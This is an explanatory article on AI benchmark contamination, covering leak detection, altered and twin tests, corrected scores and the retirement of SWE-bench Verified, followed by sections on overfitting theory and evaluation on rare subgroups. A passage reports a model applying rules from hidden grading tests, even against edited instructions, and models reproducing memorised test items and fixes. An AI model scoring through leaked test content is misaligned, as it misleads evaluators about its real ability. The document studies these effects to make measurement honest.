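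More training on fresh text weakened the effect of the copies, because they then made up a smaller share of what the model had read. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models for up to 16 times as long on new data, the loss on MATH fell for clean models but rose for contaminated ones. Fine-tuning (a shorter round of further training) on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test loss for models with few copies and raised it for models with more than 10, although most of the contaminated models improved on new problems. If a test score falls after such training, the model may be losing memorised answers while its real ability improves.

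One hundred copies is not a general threshold. The models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so 100 copies of the test, at 1.4 million tokens each, made up about a fifth of the smallest model's training text and 2% of the largest's. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, they would make up about 0.001%. However, larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The models were also too small to solve MATH problems, which is why their scores fell to almost nothing on the altered versions. A large model might reproduce some memorized solutions and work out others, and Schaeffer and colleagues say their experiments cannot show how memorization and problem-solving would combine.

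There is also evidence that gains from a leak can survive rewording. Singh built 2,048 families of small programming tasks, each of which depended on an arbitrary fact that nobody could work out, such as which of four values belonged to a made-up key. Singh fine-tuned one version of a model on the facts for half the tasks and another on the facts for the other half, then compared the two on each task. With models of 7 and 31 billion parameters, exposure raised accuracy by 3 to 11 percentage points from about 25%, the level expected from guessing. The gain was 3 to 10 points after a paraphrase, and 3 to 6 after a change in the database layout or programming interface.

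This result is consistent with the MATH experiment. The small MATH models had stored long strings of text, which were useless once the wording or numbers changed. In Singh's tasks, the leaked fact was still the right answer after the rewording. So even when a model does just as well on a reworded test, part of its score may come from a leak.

### Freshly written twins and altered tasks

Outsiders can check a finished model by writing new questions that closely resemble the old ones. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, and called the new set GSM1k. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems. Later papers give different figures for the largest drop, 13% in Al-Lawati and colleagues and 8% in Sharma and Chopra's *EsoLang-Bench* (2026).

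A twin test has the same weakness as the rebuilt ImageNet test, since the new questions may be harder. Comparing several models helps. If all their scores fall by a similar amount, the new questions are probably harder, but if one model's score falls much further than those of models with similar ability, its old score was probably inflated. The test still can't show whether that model trained on the original questions or on similar ones, and a model that did train on the originals may show no drop if it is good enough to solve both sets anyway. Once the new questions are public, later models may train on them too.

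Altering existing tasks takes less work than writing new ones. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo introduced in October 2026, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks, for example so that filenames must be lowercase. It also updates the reference solutions and grading tests to match. In a replication for *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

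It is hard to say how much of these drops comes from overfitting. The original tasks come from DeepSWE, whose makers wrote them from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the software projects concerned. According to Epoch AI, this limits contamination. The alterations may have made the tasks harder, and similar drops in two models do not settle the question. A model finished before DeepSWE appeared would be a useful control, because its developers could not have trained it on the tasks or optimised it for them.

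A more specific sign of a leak is a model's use of rules that appear only in the grading program. In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer (not the Schaeffer who led the MATH experiment) and Tilman Räuker reported this behavior in Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks for AI agents. In 23.3% of attempts, the model's output presented rules from the hidden grading tests as part of its instructions. The output of its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict such a rule, the newer model still applied the original rule.

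*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the probe with one attempt per task and used another model to judge the output. While solving tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so on 1. When the models were asked to list their instructions, the counts rose to 34 and 6 out of 66. Asking a model to list its instructions encourages it to guess, and some guesses will match. One task called for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the grader checked. Choirs have customary ranges, so the model could have guessed them. The edited tasks are better evidence, because a model that was only making sensible guesses should abandon them when the instructions contradict them.

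### Test items that a model writes out by itself

A model provides much stronger evidence when it writes out a test question that was not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for such questions in the output of four base models, which are language models that have finished their main training but have not yet been made into chat assistants. Evaluators normally give a base model a few solved examples followed by a test question, and cut off the output after the answer. The researchers instead let the models keep writing, then searched the output for other questions from the same test, excluding any that had been in the prompt.

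An item counted as leaked only if the output contained the complete question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. For programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution; a different working program did not count. Across 20 benchmarks, the results varied widely between models. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval (164 short programming problems), 85.4% of OpenBookQA (school science questions), 80.1% of GSM8K and 34.6% of GPQA-Main (graduate science questions). Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval but little of most other tests. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base reproduced 6.7%, and neither reproduced any complete item from OpenBookQA or GPQA-Main.

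After answering one HumanEval problem, ERNIE wrote out the next four in the same order as the test file, including the misspelling "examble" in one of them. Coincidence cannot explain such a match. The order suggests that the training data included a whole copy of the file, though it doesn't show whether anyone put it there on purpose.

WinoGrande produced false alarms because it consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers. A model that sees one sentence in the prompt can often construct the other. All four models "reproduced" between 12.6% and 14.4% of the benchmark, including the two with few matches on other benchmarks, and the researchers do not count this as leakage. The absence of a match does not rule out leakage, since a model may have trained on an item and still not write it out under this particular prompt.

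An evaluator can check whether a model has seen a test by comparing how probable the model finds the whole test in its published order with how probable it finds 99 random shuffles. If the published order was arbitrary and the model has never seen the file, that order will rank first by chance only 1% of the time. Oren and colleagues developed a method of this kind in 2024, and Singh notes that it gives an exact guarantee on the rate of false positives. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and it will miss a leak if the training data contained the items in a different order.

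### Correcting a contaminated score

To find out how much the leaks mattered, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recomputed each model's score with every detected item marked wrong but still counted in the total. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, dropping it from first to last among the four models.

| Base model | Original average | Leaked items earn nothing (question, options and answer all match) | Leaked items earn nothing (question alone matches) |
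|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 | 60.93 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 | 71.06 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 | 76.41 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 | 74.45 |

About half a point of each model's drop under the strict rule comes from the WinoGrande matches, which are not evidence of a leak. For DeepSeek and Hy3, that is over a third of the drop.

The corrected score is a pessimistic bound, because a model might have solved some leaked items without having seen them. ERNIE's score on OpenBookQA drops from 98.6% to 14.2%, yet DeepSeek scored 95.8% on the same test without reproducing any of it. If the search had found every leak and seeing an item never makes a model do worse on it, ERNIE's true average would lie between 68.55 and 85.17.

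The published percentages also imply that ERNIE correctly answered about 76% of the GPQA-Main items it reproduced and about 50% of the others. The other three models scored between 47% and 51% on the whole test, so 50% is a believable estimate of ERNIE's score without the leak. On OpenBookQA, the two figures are 99% and 97%. Either the leak made little difference on such an easy test, or many of the remaining items had also leaked but the search did not detect them.

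Undetected leaks can also make the corrected score too high. Exact matching misses paraphrases, and it can even miss a question that the model reproduces word for word. HumanEval+ has the same 164 questions as HumanEval, but with stricter grading and its own reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the questions but seldom the HumanEval+ solutions, so under the strict rule its corrected score was 78.66% on HumanEval+ and 3.66% on HumanEval. If a match on the question alone counts as a leak, the HumanEval+ score falls to 1.22%. The strict average of 68.55 therefore still includes credit for questions that the model had almost certainly seen.

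Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose a correction that gives partial credit. Before training, the developer plants some randomly chosen test items in the data, each a known number of times, and holds others back. After training, the developer compares the model's loss on the two groups and fits a curve that converts the loss on any item into a probability that the model has seen it. The corrected score is

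$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,m_i c_i + (1-m_i)\,y_i\,\big]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the model answered item $i$ correctly and 0 if not, $m_i$ is the estimated probability that the item was in the training data, and $c_i$ is the estimated probability that the model would have answered it correctly anyway. Suppose the model gets an item right, the chance that it had seen the item is 90%, and the chance that it would have solved it unaided is 60%. The item then earns $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.64$ of a point. Giving leaked items no credit amounts to setting $m_i$ to 1 for every detected leak and 0 for everything else, and $c_i$ to 0.

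Wei and colleagues tried this on pairs of models with 8 billion parameters. The two models in a pair were trained identically, except that one also saw test items, some of them repeated up to 256 times. The clean model's score was therefore the value that the estimate should match. A predictor based on the loss needed only about ten planted items for calibration, and planted Wikipedia passages often worked just as well. Estimating whether the model would have solved an item without seeing it in training took far more data. Simply discarding the items that the model had probably seen worked when the leaks were random. But if harder items were more likely to leak, the remaining items were too easy and the estimate was too high.

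The method has trouble with items that the model saw only once. When one such item was paired with one the model had never seen, both from MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge), comparing the model's loss on each identified the seen item 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The figure rose to 72% for items planted 16 times, and the comparison was almost always right for those planted 64 times or more. Developers can use this method to report honest scores, but outsiders can't use it to catch a dishonest one, because only the developer can plant items before training.

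### Hidden, refreshed and retired tests

Since detection and correction are both imperfect, many evaluators try to prevent leaks. The simplest way is to keep the test private. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025) describes a fully private set of tasks in banking, consulting, law and medicine that would each take an expert one to eight hours. Other benchmarks, such as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, keep adding new questions. Al-Lawati and colleagues object that outsiders cannot easily verify results on a private test, and that a changing test makes it hard to compare this year's models with last year's. They propose publishing each question only as the intermediate numbers that a model computes from it. A model could continue from those numbers to an answer, but developers couldn't use them as ordinary training text. Other models would need the numbers translated into their own internal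 format, and this translation is a large part of what the proposal has yet to work out.

Sharma and Chopra set 80 programming problems in five deliberately strange languages, one of which consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Developers have little reason to train models on such material, so leaks are unlikely. The best models solved every problem in Python or JavaScript but at most about 11% in any of the strange languages. This gap doesn't measure contamination in ordinary programming tests, because the strange languages are also hard to use.

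Evaluators can also retire a test. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after expert programmers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the test, and it advised other developers to do the same. It cited faulty grading and contamination.

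To check the grading, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 tasks that one of its earlier models had not solved reliably. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some grading tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that nobody had requested. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model had trouble with. Even so, the 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no prior knowledge of the benchmark would have struggled to score much above 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

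To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 was given the task and its solution, so a separate judge model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected line of code and its line number from a prompt containing little more than the task's ID. OpenAI published examples but did not estimate how many tasks were affected.

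The two faults made each other worse. If a grading test requires a function name that is missing from the task description, a model that has seen the original fix can supply the name, while a model that reasons well from the description fails. OpenAI first suspected a leak when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that the description did not require and linked it to a later release of the software.

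Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro, on which its probes had found fewer and milder leaks. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail with the results of leakage checks, any unstated requirements that the grading tests assume, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

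## Reducing overfitting during training

Once a test on fresh data shows that a model overfits, the developer has to change how the model is trained. The textbook explanation of overfitting, that the model is too large for its data, works well for small models but fails for deep networks. Understanding why it fails helps the developer choose a remedy.

### Bias and variance

Suppose a developer could collect many training sets of the same size from the same source and train one model on each. For any new input $x$, the models' predictions would scatter around some average. The gap between that average and the true value $f^*(x)$ is the bias, and the spread of the predictions around their average is the variance. If the labels also contain random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error splits into three parts:

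$$E\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big] = \big(E[f(x)]-f^*(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[f(x)] + \sigma^2$$

A straight line fitted to a curved relationship has high bias however much data there is. A very flexible curve has low bias but fits the noise in its training set, so its variance is high. As models grow, bias should therefore fall and variance rise, so test error should first fall and then rise in a U shape. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a textbook's conclusion that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

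### Networks that fit random labels

Deep networks routinely reach zero training error and still do well on new images, even though their design also lets them memorize random labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed this by replacing every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million weights, still matched the random labels on 100% of the training images, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than guessing. Trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training and scored 85.75% on the test. Networks could also fit images made of random pixels, and on ImageNet one fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels.

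With the same network and training settings, the gap between training and test accuracy was about 14 points in one case and 90 in the other. Any theory that limits the gap only by what the network can fit must allow a gap of 90 points in both cases, so it cannot explain the 14. The gap must also depend on the data and on which of the many perfect fits training produces.

When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, including thousands of wrong ones. Fitting this noise raised test error, but the error grew steadily with the share of random labels and did not jump to the level of guessing.

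### Why test error can peak and fall again

Belkin and colleagues proposed that the U-shaped curve is only the first half of a longer one, which they called double descent. As the model grows, test error falls, rises to a peak where the model can only just fit its training data, and then falls again. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that others had described the effect about three decades earlier, and that it also occurs in linear models, where one can follow it by hand.

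A linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of $p$ features. Fitting $n$ examples exactly means solving $n$ equations in $p$ unknown weights. With fewer features than examples, there is usually no exact solution, and the best fit averages out much of the noise. With as many features as examples, there is exactly one solution, and it reproduces the noise in every label. With more features than examples, there are infinitely many solutions, and gradient descent (the step-by-step method used to train networks) finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights if it starts from zero.

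In an invented case, the correct label equals the first feature. The first example has features (1, 0) and label 1. The second has features (1, 0.1) and a label of 1.1 instead of 1 because of noise. The only exact fit gives both features a weight of 1, because the second feature is so small in the data that it needs a large weight to account for the error of 0.1. For a new input (1, 1), the model then predicts 2 instead of 1.

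Adding a third feature, equal to 0 in the first example and 1 in the second, lets the model fit the same noise with much smaller weights. In the exact fit with the smallest weights, the first feature's weight remains 1 and the other two are about 0.01 and 0.10. The model still reproduces the noisy label perfectly, but it predicts about 1.11 for a new input (1, 1, 1).

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, worked out the average result for large problems with independent features of equal variance. Let $\gamma = p/n$, let $r^2$ be the sum of the squared true weights, and leave out the unavoidable noise in the new labels. The expected error approaches

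$$\begin{cases}\sigma^2\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } \gamma<1\\[2ex] r^2\left(1-\dfrac{1}{\gamma}\right)+\sigma^2\,\dfrac{1}{\gamma-1} & \text{if } \gamma>1\end{cases}$$

The terms with $\sigma^2$ are variance and the term with $r^2$ is bias. With 100 examples, $r^2=5$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the formula gives the values below. The last column gives the values with the best amount of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), calculated from another of their formulas.

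| Features | Bias term | Variance | Total error | Total with best weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 90 | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0 | no limit | no limit | 1.8 |
| 110 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Variance falls after the peak, but here the second descent never brings the error back down to its level at 50 features. The calculation assumes the true rule uses exactly the features available, so adding features supplies no missing information and only spreads the true pattern over more of them. Hastie and colleagues also studied cases closer to practice. If extra features capture parts of the rule that the others missed, the lowest error can lie beyond the peak. If every feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden quantities, error can keep falling as features are added.

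### Double descent in deep networks

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same shape in image classifiers and translation models. They trained versions of ResNet18, a standard image network, at many widths on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels randomised. Test error peaked near the width at which the network could first fit all its training images. Label noise made the peak higher. With clean labels, the CIFAR-10 curve only flattened, but the curve for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, still had a peak.

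"Deep Double Descent" predicts where test error will peak using effective model complexity, which it defines as the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. The peak comes where this number is close to the number of training examples. Longer training raises the complexity, so a large network's test error can fall, rise and fall again during a single run. More data moves the peak towards larger models. Some translation models did worse with 18,000 sentence pairs than with 4,000 because they could barely fit the larger set.

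Many developers will never see this peak. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers (a newer type of image network) improve with size, possibly because of early stopping and the usual training methods. The peak is a practical concern for models whose training error has only just reached zero. A slightly larger network or somewhat more data may worsen their test performance, and the effect of one small change is a poor guide to the effect of a large one.

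### When fitting noise does little harm

A perfect fit to noisy labels can even come close to the best possible average error. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, proved when this happens for the smallest-norm solution. Sort the independent directions in which the inputs vary from the largest variance to the smallest, and call the variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ The first $k$ directions are the few that matter most, and the proof gives a rule for where to draw the line. Up to constant factors, fitting the noise then adds an error of

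$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n}+\frac{n}{R_k}\right), \qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}$$

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, $R_k$ is their number. With 1,000 examples, 10 important directions and a million minor ones, the bracket is $0.01+0.001=0.011$, so the noise adds little error. With only 5,000 minor directions, it is 0.21. So the minor directions must far outnumber the examples. Their total variance must also be small compared with the number of examples, or the fit will distort the true pattern as well.

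This works because the noise ends up as small weights on directions in which inputs hardly vary, and those weights barely affect the prediction for a typical new input. The result concerns average performance on new inputs from the same source, so an attacker who can choose the input may still be able to exploit those directions. Bartlett and colleagues say that their assumptions do not hold for deep networks, even very wide ones that behave almost like linear models. The theorem therefore suggests a mechanism for them but does not guarantee that it applies. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) adds that when the size of the weights is not measured by their squares, the result can depend on whether the data follow a bell curve.

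### More data and altered copies

More training data is the most dependable remedy for overfitting because it reduces the influence of each example's noise on the model. The exception is near the peak, where the model can only just fit its training set and more data can increase error. For a regression with 1,000 features and slightly noisy labels, the formulas in Nakkiran (2019), *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, give an expected error of 0.19 with 900 examples, 1.00 with 990 and 0.01 with 2,000. If validation error rises when a developer adds data from the same source, and the model can now barely fit its training set, the remedy is to keep the new data and then add much more, enlarge the model or regularise it (limit how closely it fits the data). Variety matters too. Uselis and colleagues found that using four times as many images of familiar combinations did little to improve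 performance on unfamiliar ones.

Data augmentation makes altered copies of the training images, such as shifted, cropped or mirrored versions, and keeps their labels. The network can then no longer fit an image by its exact pixels, and it learns which changes should not affect the answer. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of random cropping and of weight decay on CIFAR-10 test accuracy:

| Network | Neither | Weight decay | Cropping | Both |
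|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75% | 86.03% | 89.31% | 89.05% |
| AlexNet | 76.07% | 77.36% | 79.66% | 81.22% |

Cropping helped both networks more than weight decay did, but the choice of network mattered more than either. Augmentation causes errors when an alteration changes the correct answer. For example, mirroring a "turn left" sign produces a "turn right" sign, so it would teach a network to confuse the two. When this happens, errors rise between the classes that the alteration makes alike. If accuracy falls on both the unaltered training images and the validation images, the alterations are probably too strong for the network to learn from.

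### Weight decay, dropout and early stopping

Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each training step, which amounts to adding a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of squared weights. A weight can then stay large only if many examples support it. In the regression example, the best penalty strength is $\sigma^2\gamma/r^2$, which rises with the noise and with the number of features per training example. A penalty of this strength removes the peak almost entirely but makes hardly any difference at 1,000 features.

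Language models trained on limited data may need far more weight decay than developers normally use. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. After they tuned weight decay along with the other settings, the larger model did better. The best weight decay ranged from 0.8 for the smallest model to 3.2 for the two largest. Too much weight decay keeps a model from learning real patterns, which raises both training and validation loss.

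Dropout sets randomly chosen intermediate values in a network to zero at each training step, so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. It is most useful when a network trains on the same examples many times. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites experiments on a 0.6-billion-parameter model in which 10% dropout with a weight decay of 0.5 lowered validation loss on limited data. Training and validation losses that both stay high suggest too much dropout or weight decay. A network can still fit noise when both methods are used, as in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, where it fitted about 90% of the random labels.

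Early stopping keeps the weights from the point in training when validation error was lowest. If validation error is still falling at the end, training was too short. In a regression whose weights start at zero, the weights grow during training, so stopping early has much the same effect as weight decay. Early stopping helps most when labels are noisy and the model is just large enough to fit them. Nakkiran and colleagues found that well-timed stopping usually removed the double-descent peak, though not for ResNets on CIFAR-100. But stopping at the first rise in validation error may miss a second fall, which in some of their experiments reached a lower error than the first.

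Developers can also reduce variance directly by averaging the predictions of several models trained from different random starting points. Kim and colleagues found that three averaged models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than they predicted for a single, infinitely large model trained on the same tokens. In large groups, the best members trained longer and with less weight decay than the best single model, so some overfitting that harms a single model may help a group. Running several models takes more compute than running one, but a single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the gain.

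### How often to repeat text

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Developers used to train language models on most of their text only once, but good text is now scarce enough that they repeat it. By 2023 the common guidance, from Muennighoff and colleagues, was that training on the same text for up to about four epochs is nearly as good as training on fresh text. In their formula, the value of each further repeat shrinks towards zero, so the formula cannot describe a model that gets worse with more training.

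Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a term for overfitting. In its simplest form, the loss of a model with $N$ parameters after $R$ extra epochs on $U$ distinct tokens is

$$L = E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{\big(U(1+R)\big)^{\beta}}+P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

where the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Repetition lowers the third term but raises the last, which grows faster for large models and small datasets. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the fitted overfitting constant $P$ by about 70%, though the formula predicts that this pays off only above a certain amount of computation.

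They also trained the models that different formulas recommended. With 500 million distinct tokens and the same amount of computation, a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for 3 epochs reached a perplexity of 17.73 (a measure of uncertainty about the next token, where lower is better). The model recommended by Muennighoff's formula, with 950 million parameters and 7 epochs of training, reached 19.34.

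Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated training with fresh text directly. A second epoch was worth 87 to 102% as much as the same amount of fresh text. On average, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about

$$R_c \approx 2.7\,(D/N)^{0.24}$$

epochs, where $D$ is the total number of training tokens, repeats included. That is about five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 300. On a fixed collection of text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

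Given more computation, Lovelace and colleagues would eventually train a larger model for fewer epochs, while Chai and Xiong would increase both model size and epochs until the loss stops improving, near $R_c$. Both studies find that larger models tolerate less repetition of the same text. Neither study's limit on repetition applies to every training recipe, since Kim and colleagues' best 300-million-parameter model trained for 16 epochs with strong weight decay. Batch size, the number of examples per training step, may also matter, because *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that smaller batches can lower validation loss when text repeats.

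Watching the validation loss is safer than fixing the number of epochs in advance. If it rises while training loss keeps falling, the model has repeated the data too many times. In about a quarter of the runs that Chai and Xiong could compare, the model trained on repeated text ended up worse than one trained on the same text once. They also found that replaying each portion of text several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, which suggests that it is better to spread repeats out.

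### The average that guides these choices

Developers choose all these settings by average error on validation data from the same source as the training data. The invented road-user classifier made 100 errors on 10,000 images, including 30 on the 50 images of cyclists at night. Suppose stronger weight decay corrected 40 of the other errors but caused the network to mislabel the 20 night-time cyclists it had previously classified correctly. Accuracy would rise from 99.0% to 99.2%, and the developer would keep the change even though the network would now mislabel every cyclist at night.

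## Measuring errors on rare cases

A developer has to score rare cases separately to detect a loss of accuracy like the one on night-time cyclists. This requires knowing which cases to separate and having enough examples of each to get a usable score.

### Rare classes, hidden subgroups and rare combinations

A rare class is an output category with few examples, such as horses in a dataset of mostly cows. Every test image already has a class label, so counting the errors in a rare class requires no extra labeling.

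A hidden subgroup is a set of cases within a class that share a property nobody labelled. For instance, the class "cyclist" may include people on recumbent bicycles. If they are labelled only as cyclists, the developer cannot count the errors on them without going back to the images.

Conditions that are each common, such as night, rain and a partly blocked view, can form a rare combination. If five independent conditions each occur in a tenth of images, all five occur together in one image in 100,000. A test set of 10,000 images would probably contain no example, even if every condition had a label. Checking conditions in pairs is more manageable. Ten yes-or-no conditions form 45 pairs with four combinations each, so covering every pair takes at most 180 checks, compared with 1,024 to cover every combination of all ten.

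When conditions overlap, it is also easy to blame errors on the wrong one. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined networks that classify patches of mammograms, and adjusted for the links between race, age, breast density and the visible signs of disease. After this adjustment, architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, was still associated with more missed abnormalities. Race and breast density were not, although density did affect the number of false alarms. Comparing accuracy on one attribute at a time could have led to different conclusions.

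### Accuracy by class and by group

Let $a_c$ be the share of test examples of class $c$ that the model gets right. This is its per-class accuracy. With $K$ classes, balanced accuracy is the plain average

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} a_c$$

and worst-group accuracy is the smallest $a_g$ among whatever groups $g$ the developer has defined. Suppose a test set has 900 cows, 90 deer and 10 horses, and the model labels everything correctly except the horses, which it calls cows. Its overall accuracy is 99%, its balanced accuracy is 67% and its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

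In this example, balanced accuracy gives each horse 90 times as much weight as each cow. Whether that is appropriate depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Balanced accuracy is also an average, so it can still be high when the model does very badly on one class but well on fifty others. Worst-group accuracy is low whenever the model does badly on a group the developer has listed, but it doesn't cover groups that nobody thought of.

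None of these measures lowers the rare class's score when a model wrongly predicts that class. If a second model finds all 10 horses but also labels 10 of the other 990 animals as horses, its accuracy on horses is 100%, yet half of its "horse" labels are wrong. Developers should therefore also report precision for rare classes, which in this example is the share of "horse" labels that are correct.

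### Hidden subgroups in medical images

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, showed that a single class label can hide important differences between cases. One of the networks they studied checks chest X-rays for signs of 14 conditions, including pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the air out.

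The radiologist then labelled whether each pneumothorax case in the test set had a drain, and 80% did. The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random X-ray without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. When the network reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time if there was a drain and 60% if there was not.

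The drain is a shortcut of the kind that Geirhos and colleagues describe. It makes the headline score dangerously misleading, because a patient with a drain is already under treatment, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill. Reporting accuracy for each of the 14 conditions would not have revealed the problem, because treated and untreated cases have the same label.

Looking through errors in this way works only if the auditor recognises the pattern, and a very rare subgroup may produce too few errors to form one. Experts can also list the important subgroups in advance and label them in the test set. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a network that detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures. It found only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (breaks across the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but about 7 of the 12 misses.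 However, experts may leave out an important subgroup, and new treatments or diseases can make the list obsolete.

Rarity is also a poor guide to difficulty. In a set of bone and joint X-rays, images showing metal hardware made up 11% of the abnormal cases, and a network detected them with an AUC of 0.98. Degenerative joint disease made up 43%, but the network's AUC for it was 0.76. The original labels had marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, so the network was trained and scored on poor labels for this group.

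A program can also search for subgroups by clustering images that have similar internal features in the network, then comparing the clusters' error rates. This worked well for pneumothorax, where 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On the bone and joint X-rays, the clusters hardly separated the known subgroups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to a likely reason. Training encourages a network to ignore variation unrelated to the labels, so its features may no longer contain the property that a subgroup shares.

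Hospital records rarely include properties of the image signal itself, so they are not a substitute. This matters for fixing errors as well as measuring them because, according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), methods that train a model to do better on its worst group typically assume that the developer can already define the groups, at least approximately.

### A camera-trap model with 99% accuracy on rare species

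Even when every rare case is labelled, test results can hide errors on those cases. In *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes*, Liu and Burghardt (2026) trained classifiers on the NACTI wildlife photographs, which cover 48 kinds of animal. Because more than half of the images show domestic cows, they kept at most 100,000 images per class, which left 816,495. They cropped each image to the animal and randomly assigned 80% of the images to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing.

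They then fine-tuned the same pretrained network separately with four losses: cross-entropy, which is the standard loss for classifiers, and three that give more influence to rare classes or difficult images. The table shows the accuracies (in per cent) of the versions trained with a scheduler, which reduces the training step size when progress on the validation data stalls. ENA, Caltech and Missouri are independent camera-trap collections.

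| Loss | Own test, all species | Own test, tail species | ENA | Caltech | Missouri |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 99.34 | 99.22 | 48.27 | 62.09 | 31.91 |
| Focal | 99.31 | 99.20 | 49.78 | 62.99 | 22.45 |
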